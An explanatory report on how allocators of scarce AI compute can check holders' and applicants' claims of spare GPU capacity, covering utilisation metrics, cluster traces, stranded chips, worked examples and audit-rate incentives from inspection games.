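# Verifying claims of spare compute before scarce frontier capacity is allocated

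## What a claim of spare capacity says and why it needs checking

Verifying spare compute means checking what an organisation claims about its AI computing capacity before anyone else relies on the claim. This capacity is scarce, and public research programmes, governments, cloud providers and teams inside AI companies all decide who receives it. Any body that makes these decisions is an allocator, and the organisation that owns or controls the chips is the holder. Allocators mostly hear from holders offering spare machines or from applicants who say they have none to spare and ask for more. In either case the allocator usually cannot see the machines, so it decides using unchecked numbers.

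Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which opened compute to startups, drew over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months, according to TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*. The article is an opinion piece by an employee of io.net, a company with an interest in pooling idle chips. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the chip on which most AI work runs, reserved or used for one hour. The applicants wanted to reserve enough GPU-hours to keep about 31,000 chips running continuously for 90 days.

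### Chips, clusters and reservations

A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many calculations at the same time, which is what AI models need. A server, or node, usually holds several GPUs, and a cluster is a large set of nodes on a shared network. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 155,410 GPUs from several makers, which the Chinese company Alibaba runs for 81 of its own departments. Each access switch connects 32 to 64 eight-GPU nodes, so groups of 256 to 512 GPUs can exchange data at full speed. Traffic that leaves a group passes through more switches and slows down. In one of Alibaba's tests, GPUs under the same switch combined their results with 27% more bandwidth than GPUs under different switches.

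Bandwidth matters because no single chip could hold one of the largest models or finish training it in a reasonable time. Developers split the job over thousands of chips, which must pool their partial results at every step before any of them can begin the next, so one slow link delays the whole group. The job therefore needs all its chips at once, for weeks. The largest generative-AI job in the Alibaba data held over 2,000 GPUs at once and used more than 800,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 17 days on 2,000 chips. Bigger jobs exist, but Li and colleagues left out the pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) of the very largest models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters. Frontier compute means large blocks of the newest chips on one fast network.

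Users of a shared cluster seldom choose their own machines. They tell a scheduler, a program that decides which job runs where and when, how many chips they want and for how long. Slurm, a scheduler widely used on research systems, scores each waiting job. According to *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a report on British research computing, the score depends on how long the job has waited, the user's recent consumption, the service tier and the job's size. Administrators choose the weights. The job with the highest score starts first, and the scheduler fits smaller jobs into the gaps where they do not delay it. Because the scheduler cuts off any job that exceeds its requested time, users ask for more time than they expect to need. The chips and hours that the scheduler sets aside are the job's reservation, which stays in place even if the job does not use them.

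Occupancy is the share of a cluster's capacity that users have reserved, and utilisation is the share that does computation. A cluster can be fully reserved while much of it is idle. Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed seven British operators and public bodies and found that allocation records capture only occupancy and that facilities almost universally charge for occupancy.

Some jobs hold a place on a machine without ever computing. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined 40 million execution records from the same Alibaba cluster and found that in 52.70% of them the job was placed on a machine but never became ready to compute. That figure is a share of records, not of hours held, and most of the records are for small jobs, with a median request of one GPU. Among training jobs, 91.6% did become ready, so the finding is less relevant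 to the large runs that frontier allocators care about.

A utilisation figure also needs a stated method. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) proposes sampling every node once a minute and calling it idle when GPU use stays under 5% for 30 minutes. Under this rule, a node running steadily at 6% would count as busy. FLOP utilisation, a stricter measure, divides the arithmetic operations performed on the model by the maximum the chips could have performed in the same time.

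### From chips bought to chips usable

For an allocator, spare capacity means chips that are installed, powered, working, not promised to anyone, and available on the dates and in the block size a job requires. Each condition excludes some of the chips a holder has paid for.

*What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) defines dark GPUs as those a company has bought but cannot switch on or use fully. The main example comes from Business Insider, which reported in October 2026 that Amazon's cloud arm expected about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August and around $3 billion a month afterwards, under a programme that lets Amazon take ownership early. Some of the racks went to warehouses because the sites meant for them lacked electricity. An Amazon spokesperson called this staging of hardware "best business practice", and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* cautions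 that the report does not establish that all the incoming systems are idle. For an allocator, the example shows that a list of chips a company owns may include chips in a warehouse.

A claim can also be checked against the holder's power supply. One of these racks holds 72 GPUs and can draw up to 142 kilowatts, so 4,096 such chips fill 57 racks and need about 8 megawatts before the site's own cooling. A holder without that much spare power does not have the capacity it claims. Contracted power also overstates usable power. TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* reports that Rod Evans, an Nvidia vice-president, said a contract for 100 megawatts yields 93 "with a bit of luck". He said this at an event where Nvidia and its partner Vertiv were presenting their plans for more efficient sites, so both companies have an interest in the size of the loss.

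Working chips can sit idle and still be unavailable. Alibaba's departments reserve GPUs for daily peaks, equipment failures and busy sales events. These GPUs are idle late at night but are not spare, because the departments must be able to use them at once. Alibaba also fills gaps in the same cluster with cheap low-priority jobs that the scheduler may evict, so some chips counted as occupied could be free within minutes. An allocator has to ask whether the holder counted each group as spare. A supplier may also delay promised capacity when another customer offers more money. The TechRadar opinion piece repeats an account from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which a startup signed a contract for GPUs, then heard at the last minute that it would wait three more months because a bigger customer had offered three times the price.

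The remaining free GPUs may be in the wrong places. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) defines node fragmentation as free GPUs being spread across many nodes, so that a large job cannot start even though the total would be enough. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) separates the partly filled nodes that a scheduler could clear by moving jobs together from those that no scheduler could. For example, two five-GPU jobs cannot share an eight-GPU node, so they occupy two nodes and leave three GPUs stranded on each. A holder's figure may therefore be true only after it has moved other people's jobs, and the allocator should know whether it has done so. Li and colleagues report further obstacles at Alibaba: free GPUs on nodes with no CPUs left to support them, in the wrong part of the network, or of the wrong model, since over 99% of jobs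 there specify a particular one. That cluster is shared and has a very mixed set of GPUs, so a dedicated cluster of identical chips should have fewer of these problems.

### A worked example

Suppose a holder with 16,384 GPUs claims that 4,096 of them are spare for 90 days, or 4,096 × 90 × 24 = 8,847,360 GPU-hours. Of those 4,096 GPUs, 300 are broken, and the holder has promised 1,000 to a customer from day 30. An allocator wants to place a job that needs 3,072 GPUs for the full 90 days.

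| | Days 1–30 | Days 31–90 | All 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed spare | 4,096 GPUs | 4,096 GPUs | 8,847,360 GPU-hours |
| Working and unpromised | 3,796 GPUs | 2,796 GPUs | 6,759,360 GPU-hours |
| Needed by the job | 3,072 GPUs | 3,072 GPUs | 6,635,520 GPU-hours |
| Difference | +724 GPUs | −276 GPUs | +123,840 GPU-hours |

The job needs 123,840 fewer GPU-hours than the total available, but it cannot run to completion because it will be 276 chips short after day 30. The 724 chips left unused in the first month cannot make up for that shortage later. A job that could change size partway through without loss would finish on day 89, but this one needs 3,072 chips from start to finish. An allocator that compares only total GPU-hours will approve it, and the shortage will appear a month into the run.

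Even 3,796 is optimistic for the first month, because it counts every working chip as usable, and large jobs generally need whole nodes. If the 300 failures fall in as few nodes as possible, they take out 38 of the 512 eight-GPU nodes and leave 3,792 chips in complete nodes. If every failure is in a different node, only 212 complete nodes remain, with 1,696 chips, and the job cannot start on day 1 either.

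A utilisation meter would not have settled whether the capacity was spare, because it reads zero both for broken chips and for promised chips whose customer has not started using them.

### Two false claims and what they cost

A claim is overstated when the holder says it has more spare capacity than it can deliver. A seller of compute can win a contract this way, and a site seeking public money can look better than its rivals. A claim is understated when a holder that wants more compute hides capacity it already has idle. A company can gain subsidised hours by doing this, and a team inside a company can keep a private reserve for its next deadline. Either kind of claim can be made without a deliberate lie. For example, a department whose chips are all reserved may report in good faith that it has nothing free, because its records show only reservations.

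The two errors have different consequences for an allocator. If it accepts the 4,096 figure and places the job, the job runs for 30 days, uses 2,211,840 GPU-hours and then stops. The team can resume elsewhere if it saved its progress and somebody has another block of 3,072 chips, but by then the allocator may have turned down other offers.

Suppose the same holder applies for compute and conceals the 2,796 chips that really are free for all 90 days. If it requests and receives another 2,796, it takes 6,039,360 GPU-hours that it did not need. That would fill about eighteen requests of the average size made to Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which is about 335,000 GPU-hours.

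Overstatement also tends to come to light, because one day the chips are not there. Understatement causes no problem that anyone would notice. The award gets used, the project reports look normal, and the applicants who lost out never learn why. An allocator that relies on complaints will therefore hear about overstatement but almost never about understatement. Suspicion can also do harm, since an allocator that wrongly rejects an honest offer leaves working chips idle.

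### Methods built for treaties

Most technical methods for checking claims about compute come from research on international AI agreements, under which states might agree to limit or test very large training runs. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, that research concentrates on chips because frontier AI needs a great many of them and they are physical things that an inspector can detect and count. The party that makes a claim about its compute is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split the verifier's job into checking that declared uses were what the prover said they were and checking that there were no undeclared uses. They consider only large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

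In that setting, the prover wants to show that it did little computation, or at least nothing large that it has not declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one method, compute accounting. The prover declares its jobs, and the verifier re-runs parts of them to confirm the declaration. The verifier then compares the total declared computation with the most the prover's chips could have done. If the difference is too small for a forbidden training run, the prover has shown that it did not hide one.

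An applicant for more compute wants to show that its machines are busy, and would willingly present a full ledger of their work. That ledger settles less for an allocator than for a treaty verifier, who can stop once permitted work explains the hours. The allocator must also ask whether the work was needed, because an applicant can fill idle chips by repeating old jobs or choosing wasteful settings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions that chips often redo operations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. This complicates a treaty verifier's accounting, but an allocator could also mistake the repeated operations, a third of the total, for evidence that the applicant needs more compute.

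A holder that offers spare chips is more like the treaty prover, since both claim that their machines are not doing something. A power meter that could expose a secret training run could also expose "spare" chips already working for somebody else, but not the 1,000 chips promised from day 30. The UN board's list of things that verifiers might one day check includes the number of chips in use, their energy consumption and their location, but not contracts that have yet to begin. The scale also differs. A check designed to find thousands of chips can tolerate missing 276, but here those 276 chips, 1.7% of the holder's fleet, are the only reason the job fails.

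One idea in the UN board's brief puts the check at the moment of allocation. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would verify the notification before granting access to large-scale capacity. The provider would then know who is about to train what, but would still know nothing about the chips the developer already has.

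## How much capacity is idle in measured clusters

Operators and vendors have measured many working clusters and report unused shares from about 7% to 95%, mostly because they measured different things. Some counted the chips that nobody had reserved, while others measured how little work the reserved chips did.

### Different readings from one chip

The simplest measure is occupancy, which Li and colleagues call the GPU allocation ratio. An operator can calculate it from the scheduler's records without looking at the chips.

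The figure that monitoring tools usually label "GPU utilisation" comes from NVML, NVIDIA's library for managing its chips. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time in the last sample period (between a sixth of a second and a second) when at least one kernel, a piece of a program that runs on the chip, was running. The counter therefore records whether anything was running, however small.

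An NVIDIA A100 GPU has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks of cores that do its calculations. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) compares two NVIDIA counters by running an endless loop on varying numbers of these SMs. The NVML counter can read 100% when a job keeps only one SM busy. The paper switches to the other counter, SM activity, which also registers how many SMs are busy.

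Power draw can be measured from outside the chip, but it does not fall to zero when the work stops. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) uses the term "execution-idle" for a state in which a job is still on the chip and the chip does little work but keeps consuming energy. FLOP utilisation stays far below 100% even in a well-run training job, because chips spend part of their time fetching data from memory and exchanging results with other chips.

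Suppose a chip has 100 SMs and a power limit of 400 watts, and one customer reserves it for an hour. For the first 12 minutes, the chip draws 80 watts while it waits for the customer's program to load data. For the next 36 minutes, the program runs on 25 SMs at 20% of their top speed because they keep waiting for memory, and the chip draws 180 watts. For the last 12 minutes, the program runs on all 100 SMs at 45% of their top speed, and the chip draws 380 watts.

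| Measure | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 60 of 60 minutes reserved | 100% |
| GPU utilisation counter (NVML) | 48 of 60 minutes with a kernel running | 80% |
| Power draw | average of 200 watts out of 400 | 50% |
| SM activity | (36 × 25% + 12 × 100%) ÷ 60 | 35% |
| FLOP utilisation | (36 × 5% + 12 × 45%) ÷ 60 | 12% |

All five readings are correct, so an applicant seeking more chips can truthfully quote the 100%, and a company selling efficiency software the 12%. An allocator can't tell from either number whether anyone else could have used the chip. The chip was completely free only while the data loaded, and the customer needed it again 12 minutes later.

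The averaging period also changes the result. NVIDIA's *Measuring the GPU Occupancy of Multi-stream Workloads*, which uses "occupancy" to mean SM activity, not reservations, separates gross utilisation, averaged over the whole period, from net utilisation, averaged only over the moments when some SM was busy. For the chip above, gross utilisation is 35% and net utilisation is 44%. A holder that reports the net figure leaves out the time when no SM was busy.

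The best-known FLOP utilisation figure for a frontier developer is second-hand. The Information reported that Elon Musk's xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and a FLOP utilisation of around 11%, according to a person who had seen the number in an internal memo. The figure is evidence that xAI could get more out of the chips it already had, which would matter if it asked an allocator for more. It does not show that the other 89%, or 445,000 GPUs, were spare. The chip in the example scores 12% even though its customer held it for the full hour and ran something on it for 48 minutes.

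### The 5% figure

The most widely quoted number on idle GPUs comes from Cast AI (2026), which sells software for cutting cloud costs. Its *State of Kubernetes Optimization Report* gives an average GPU utilisation of 5% in clusters that its users rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The clusters run Kubernetes, a program many businesses use to run their applications across a pool of machines. The GPU data runs from January 2025 to April 2026. The report gives the sample as "tens of thousands" of clusters, and Knowles (2026), in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*, gives it as 23,000.

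Cast AI measured this directly instead of surveying managers, and did so before each organisation switched on Cast AI's automation. But these organisations had come to a company that sells cost reduction, so the sample probably contains more waste than a random one would. And if Cast AI averaged over clusters instead of chips, a cluster with four GPUs counted as much as one with 4,000.

Cast AI sells autonomous optimisation, so it has a commercial interest in how people read the 5% average. In the company's press release, its president, Laurent Gil, said that "95% of GPU capacity is doing nothing" and called autonomous optimisation the only rational response. A GPU that answers customers' questions all day may do a little work every second and still average 5%, so the average does not show that 95% of capacity is doing nothing.

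The report also uses "utilisation" for two different quantities. In one example, utilisation was around 100% in a cluster that gave every program its own GPU, and rose to between 200% and 300% after Cast AI's software made programs share GPUs. A share of time cannot exceed 100%, so this figure most likely counts the GPUs that programs requested for each GPU installed. By that measure, the cluster was already at 100% while it was using its GPUs wastefully.

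Some of Cast AI's clusters did much better than 5%. One organisation averaged 49% on H200 chips and 30% on the older H100s. Its H200 cluster, which the report presents as good practice, had 136 GPUs, less than a twentieth of the 3,072 used by the job in the earlier example.

The 5% figure is of little use to an allocator of frontier compute. Cast AI attributes the low average partly to companies that size their capacity for peak demand, and to models that sit idle between bursts of requests on dedicated GPUs. Large training runs don't depend on customer requests, and the sample includes no data centres that companies built for themselves. The figure does describe a business that rents a few GPUs to serve a model and then applies for more, and an allocator could reasonably ask that applicant whether its models could share chips.

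### What cluster traces show

In autumn 2024, Sheinberg and colleagues collected a trace (an operator's log of the jobs on a cluster and what they used) from a research cluster of 319 A100 GPUs at Princeton University, reading SM activity ten times a second. In the ten days they analysed, 150 users from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs. Jobs that needed one GPU typically waited nearly two hours to start, and jobs that needed several typically waited two days. Yet SM activity across the cluster averaged 29%, and half of the single-GPU jobs averaged less than 5%.

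Long queues therefore do not show that a cluster is busy. If a Princeton department had cited its queue as proof of need, the queue would have reflected how the scheduler worked rather than how much compute the department needed. Very little of the unused capacity came from jobs that never used their GPU. These made up about 18% of all jobs but only 2.82% of reserved GPU time, most of it in a few jobs that held chips for more than eight hours. The rest of the unused capacity was spread through jobs that used their chips lightly or intermittently.

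Li and colleagues collected a far larger trace at Alibaba, covering 14 million jobs over six months. High-priority jobs held 68% of the GPUs on average, and the low-priority jobs that fill the gaps raised the total to 93%. An allocator who saw only the 93% figure would conclude that Alibaba had almost no spare capacity.

The results for SM activity are very different. Online inference, in which finished models answer live requests, accounts for more than half of Alibaba's workload, and its median SM activity was 6%. That is close to Cast AI's 5%, although Alibaba's cluster is very different and Alibaba had no optimisation service to promote in its paper. Memory limits also contribute to the low figure, and better scheduling would not remove them. Generative models serving live requests filled 94% of their GPUs' memory while using 5% of the SMs, so a second large model would not have fitted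 beside them.

Training jobs had the highest SM activity of any job type at Alibaba, and it stayed level day and night. The Information reported that low utilisation is less of a problem for inference than for developing new models, because finished models can be run more predictably. These findings seem to conflict because the two sources measure different things. A chip can keep all its SMs busy during training and still complete few of the operations it is capable of, and a chip serving customers can be efficient during each request but idle between requests.

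Queue times at Alibaba were as misleading as at Princeton, but in the opposite direction. The median job waited one second, which is weak evidence of spare capacity. Each department cannot request more than its quota, so any demand above the quota never reaches the queue.

Zhang and Liao, who found that many Alibaba jobs never became ready to compute, also estimated how many GPUs such jobs would hold by replaying the records through a simulated scheduler. When the scheduler admitted jobs in order of arrival, jobs that never became ready held 43.64% of the GPUs. When it instead gave priority to the jobs that a statistical model rated most likely to become ready, the share fell to 27.15%. Occupancy was about 98.5% in both cases, so a verifier who checked only occupancy would have missed the improvement. The simulation assumes that a job's chance of becoming ready does not depend on when it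 starts. They acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, for example when many jobs start at once on the same machine.

Neither the Princeton nor the Alibaba trace includes the largest training runs. The closest evidence comes from *SAKURAONE* (2026), which describes a cluster one organisation used to develop large language models. Large jobs there kept GPU utilisation high and took up most of the reserved time. There were more small jobs, but they spent most of their time below 20% utilisation. If other developers' clusters look similar, a developer's average utilisation will depend heavily on how much of its fleet is running a large training job that month. A single reading taken between runs could make a developer's utilisation look unusually low, and one taken during a run could hide low utilisation on its research GPUs.

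Large runs also lose computing time to failures. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a tracing system that has run for more than six months on a production training cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. One of its main uses is to find faults in which a chip keeps working but slows down. One such fault can hold back thousands of healthy chips, just as a slow network link can. The system narrows the search from tens of thousands of processes to fewer than ten suspects, and adds less than 2% to the running time. TechRadar reports that, according to Nvidia's Rod Evans, a site loses about 10% of its power to badly configured racks, failures and restarts. His figure is a share of electricity, so it cannot be added to the idle shares in the traces.

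### Chips that no meter counts

These measurements all exclude uninstalled chips, which produce no usage data. A holder could show 95% occupancy across its data centres and still have billions of dollars' worth of chips in storage.

The Amazon deliveries from the previous section are the best-documented case. According to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026), which relays Business Insider's account of internal Amazon emails, at least one team had no clear plan for moving its incoming racks into data centres. Amazon denied that it lacked an overall deployment plan. TechRadar's *The gaming GPU shortage might be happening for a reason*, also citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon used to pay for racks only after installing them. Under the new arrangement, its purchase records are now a less reliable guide to its working capacity.

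It is unclear how common this is at other companies. Infobae repeats an estimate by Ed Zitron, a commentator critical of AI spending, that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips across the industry may be in storage or without power. No count of chips supports that range, so an allocator should not rely on it. The Amazon emails are stronger evidence, but they cover one company, and the journalists who cite them all rely on the same Business Insider report.

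Stored chips are a problem for an allocator mainly when their owner applies for more. The owner could truthfully say that all its working machines are full, but any new chips would go into the warehouse too, whereas time on somebody else's powered cluster would help. Infobae reports that an Amazon infrastructure executive expected construction workers in west Texas to stay on site for the two or three years that projects there would take. Chips that must wait that long for a building are not spare for a job that starts next month, so it makes sense to ask holders when they expect power as well as how many chips they have.

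### Which idle time could go to someone else

A pause of a few seconds between two training steps is too short for another job to use, because the cluster must first fetch that job's software, start it and prepare the chip. Other jobs can use longer gaps if the owner agrees to release the chips and can get them back quickly. Alibaba pays its departments a rebate for releasing chips this way. A department marks a task as "standby", the system suspends the task but keeps it on the machine, and a low-priority job takes over the GPU. When the owner wants the GPU back, the low-priority job has up to 60 seconds to save its work and leave, and takes 13 seconds on average.

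Departments released as many as 10,000 GPU-hours through this scheme around midnight, and low-priority jobs used about 90% of the released hours. By filling these hours and other gaps, the low-priority jobs account for the rise in occupancy from 68% to 93%, an increase of about 39,000 GPUs. So other work can use some of the capacity that a holder keeps for peaks, but only if that work can stop at a minute's notice. Most of Alibaba's offline inference, such as generating data in bulk, can stop that quickly. A training run that needs all its chips at once would halt whenever an owner took back even one GPU.

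Holders may also refuse to release capacity. Gil writes in Cast AI's report that giving up chips a company might not get back feels riskier than overpaying for them. An allocator that wants holders to admit to idle chips may have to pay them and guarantee the chips' return, as Alibaba does for its departments.

Capacity inside a partly used chip is harder to share. Sheinberg and colleagues think that running several jobs on one GPU could recover much of Princeton's unused capacity. Alibaba supports this, but its users seldom choose it because jobs on the same chip slow one another down and large models leave no free memory. Sharing can work for small models with a single owner. Cast AI reports that its customer ALLEN Digital cut costs by more than 70% by putting seven models on shared GPUs and making other changes. But no allocator could combine the unused fractions of thousands of chips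 into a block of frontier compute.

Some idle GPUs are also unusable for large jobs because of their location in the cluster. Li and colleagues tested how many 128-GPU jobs Alibaba's cluster could accept using only H20s, an Nvidia model. It had room for 32 such jobs, or 4,096 GPUs, if each job's chips could be anywhere in the cluster, but only 17 if each job had to fit under one network switch. The single-switch requirement cut the number of 256-GPU jobs from 15 to 4, and the number of A100 jobs to zero at both sizes. A holder that counted idle H20s could therefore have claimed 4,096 spare GPUs in good faith, although only 1,024 were available in well-connected blocks of 256.

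In simulations, the same problem appears to get worse on busy clusters. In one replay of recorded jobs, *COMPASS-ABS* compares six existing schedulers over 90 minutes in which large jobs were waiting throughout. Between 80% and 90% of the GPUs were in use, which left enough free for the next job in the queue. But most of the blocked jobs needed more than 30 completely empty eight-GPU nodes, and only 20 to 30 were available. Under five of the six schedulers, the entire delay was attributable to free GPUs being scattered across nodes.

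A holder can consolidate some of its scattered chips by moving jobs. Alibaba does this routinely, and in a two-month replay its method cut the number of partly filled nodes by 20.2%. But Alibaba cannot move the 40% of tasks that departments have marked as too critical to disturb. An allocator can treat a scattered block as reclaimable if the holder has shown which jobs it would move and has the right to move them.

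When chips will become free is also uncertain. Only about 20% of the Princeton jobs had run times within a factor of two of what their users requested, and a third ran until they hit their time limit. A holder that promises 1,000 GPUs from the first of the month may be relying on similar requests. The promise is safer if the chips are already empty or their users' contracts have a fixed end date.

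The largest transfer of capacity in 2026 involved a whole site, so nobody had to gather scattered chips or work around another customer's jobs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks big data centres, records that on 6 May Anthropic announced an agreement with SpaceX to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a site that xAI built. The announcement gave the capacity as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI found roughly consistent with its own estimates. The agreement does not prove that the GPUs were idle beforehand, since the previous user may have moved its work elsewhere. The capacity became available because its holder was willing to give up the entire site, a decision nobody could have predicted from utilisation readings.

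## Why claims are misstated, in theory and simulation

How accurately holders and applicants report to an allocator depends largely on what they gain or lose by telling the truth. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules under which people with private information do best by reporting it honestly.

### What an inflated request gains

Some sharing rules reward exaggeration. Under dominant resource fairness, the scheduler equalizes users' shares of the resource each needs most, such as GPUs or memory. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) describes two users, A and B, who run the same task on a system with room for four copies of it. If both report their real needs, each gets two copies. If B inflates its request, B can end up with three and A with one. The paper suggests setting a minimum request size and scaling smaller requests up to it, but small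 users can then no longer request exactly what they need.

People gain less by exaggerating their needs when the allocator limits everyone. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) models a planner who divides a fixed stock among people whose demand only they know. When the stock is scarce, the planner's ideal rule limits even the highest requests, so exaggerating brings little extra. An allocator that grants some requests in full and rejects the rest would lack this protection.

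### Choosing how much time to request

Users who can't predict a job's running time also pad the hours they reserve, to avoid being cut off. Zachariadis and colleagues model this choice. Padding makes the job harder to place, so the user waits longer, and it may bring a penalty later. The user picks the request with the highest expected utility:

E[V − κW − h]

- E is the average over all the running times the job might turn out to have.
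- V is what the finished job is worth to the user.
- κ (kappa) is what each hour of waiting costs the user.
- W is the number of hours between submitting the job and starting it. It depends on the request, because short jobs fit into gaps more easily.
- h is the penalty that the allocator imposes afterwards. It depends on the hours requested, the hours used and the user's past record.

If the scheduler cuts the job off, the user gets nothing for it.

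For example, suppose a job is worth 100 to its user and has an 80% chance of needing 10 hours and a 20% chance of needing 20. Each hour of waiting lowers the user's utility by 1. A 10-hour request starts after 5 hours and a 20-hour request after 12. The table gives the user's expected utility under three sets of rules.

| Rule | Request 10 hours | Request 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler cuts off overruns, no penalty | 0.8 × (100 − 5) = 76 | 100 − 12 = 88 |
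| Scheduler cuts off overruns and charges 2 per unused hour | 76 | 88 − (0.8 × 10 × 2) = 72 |
| Scheduler pauses overruns for 5 hours, then resumes them, no penalty | (0.8 × 95) + (0.2 × 90) = 94 | 88 |

With no penalty, the user asks for 20 hours, although the job will probably need only 10. With any charge above 1.5 per unused hour, the user requests 10 instead, but then there is a 20% chance that the scheduler kills the job after 10 hours and wastes all of them. Pausing the job instead of killing it removes the reason to request extra hours, provided the job can save its progress. It also gives users a reason to request one hour, start early and overrun, so the version that Zachariadis and colleagues describe includes a charge for each hour of overrun.

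The simulations did not test any of this, since they include no penalties and no users who choose their requests strategically. The model explains why people pad requests but gives no evidence of how large a penalty should be.

The penalty also depends on the allocator having a record to check. A scheduler logs how long each job ran, so an inflated request shows up afterwards. A company that hides idle chips in its own data centre leaves the allocator no such log, so the allocator has to go and look for them.

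### How often an allocator must catch a false claim

The allocator doesn't have to catch every false claim, only enough of them that lying stops paying. Let g be what an applicant gains from a false claim that nobody discovers, and F what it loses if the allocator catches it, both compared with telling the truth. Let p be the chance of being caught. A false claim then brings (1 − p)g − pF on average, and the truth brings zero. Honesty pays when pF is at least (1 − p)g, which rearranges to:

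p ≥ g / (g + F)

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition for arms-control treaties, written as a limit on the chance that inspectors miss a violation.

If a claimant gains 1 million GPU-hours from a false claim and loses 3 million if caught, the threshold probability of detection is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. At that probability, the claimant has a 75% chance of gaining 1 million and a 25% chance of losing 3 million, so the expected gain is zero.

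The threshold depends on whether a caught applicant keeps its gain. The formula assumes that it loses the 1 million it gained and a further 3 million. If it has already used the award and the allocator can only impose the 3 million penalty, the threshold becomes g/F, or 33%. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses this second version.

Public programmes often give compute away, so the main thing they can withhold is future awards. An applicant barred from three rounds worth 1 million GPU-hours each loses 3 million only if it would have won all three. If it would have won one, F is 1 million and the threshold rises to 50%. A startup that has already used its hours and never plans to apply again would lose nothing if caught, so no audit rate would deter it.

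Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, study an allocator that repeatedly awards a single resource to one member of a fixed group, charges nothing, and can audit the winner only after the award. An audit therefore comes too late to refuse a liar the award, and can only reduce the liar's chances in later rounds. In their mechanism, the number of audits grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 100 rounds to 1,000 adds no more audits than going from 10 to 100. The total loss from giving the resource to the wrong applicant stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are.

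But the guaranteed limit on audits also grows with the cube of the number of applicants. With 200 applicants, as in Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, that cube is 8 million, so the guarantee is useless even if far fewer audits would be enough in practice. The mechanism suits a few teams inside one company that compete for the same cluster every week. Even there, it assumes that the resource's value to each team varies around a fixed pattern.

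### Auditing often and auditing well

The chance that a false claim is caught is the share of claims the allocator audits multiplied by the chance that an audit detects a false claim. To reach 25%, the allocator must audit a quarter of claims if audits always detect false ones, or half of claims if audits detect only half of the false ones. If audits detect only 10%, auditing every claim still gives only a 10% chance of catching a false one.

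*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar case for companies that handle personal data. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a faulty one that it inspects, so it catches any given fault 32% of the time. Over three yearly audits, the chance rises to about 69%. The calculation treats each year as a fresh draw, which is reasonable if the auditor picks a new random set of controls each time, but wrong if its method can't detect the fault at all. For example, an allocator that reads only the standard GPU utilisation counter will miss a dummy program every year.

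Applicants can also choose how to cheat. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) compares the gain from each kind of cheating with how clearly checks reveal it. The kind with the largest gain relative to how clearly it is revealed determines how strong the penalties must be. An audit that finds 80% of undeclared chips but only 5% of dummy jobs will mostly encourage applicants to run dummy jobs, so the 80% figure overstates the protection the audit gives.

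If the penalty is fixed, larger false claims need a higher chance of detection to deter them. With a penalty of 3 million GPU-hours, deterring a false claim worth 9 million requires a 75% chance of detection. If the allocator instead sets the penalty at three times the gain, a 25% chance is enough for a claim of any size.

False accusations also raise the threshold, because they make honesty less attractive. In Avenhaus's version of the problem, an honest party suffers a loss whenever the inspector wrongly accuses it. If an honest applicant has a 10% chance of losing 1 million GPU-hours this way, the threshold in the example rises from 25% to 27.5%.

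Applicants' beliefs about the audit rate matter as much as the rate itself. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds that an announced audit rate deters people who can see that the auditor sticks to it, whereas people who face hidden audits respond to the rate they guess, which may be lower. Applicants have reason to doubt an unannounced rate, because if everyone is honest, audits find nothing and the allocator will be tempted to cut them to save money, which would make lying worthwhile again. The allocator can avoid this by publishing the rate and keeping to it, but it should not reveal which claims it will audit.

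According to a 1997 newspaper report that Avenhaus discusses, fines covered only about half the cost of ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. He calculates that the right inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and says Munich's rate was about right. He suggests the fines fell short partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and could predict the checks. He also points out that if inspectors checked everyone, all the passengers would pay and there would be no fines to collect. Similarly, an allocator can't judge its audits by the GPU-hours they recover, since a low figure could mean that the audits deter false claims or that they miss them.

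A detection rate high enough to deter cheating can still miss most of it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a treaty between two countries racing to develop AI. At the detection rate that just removes the incentive to cheat, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. For a treaty, one success could be disastrous. An allocator at the 25% threshold would miss three out of four false claims, but it would lose only a limited number of GPU-hours on each, so a modest audit rate suits allocators better than treaty inspectors. The calculation assumes that applicants weigh gains and losses in this way, and some will be careless or overconfident.

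### What the simulations tested

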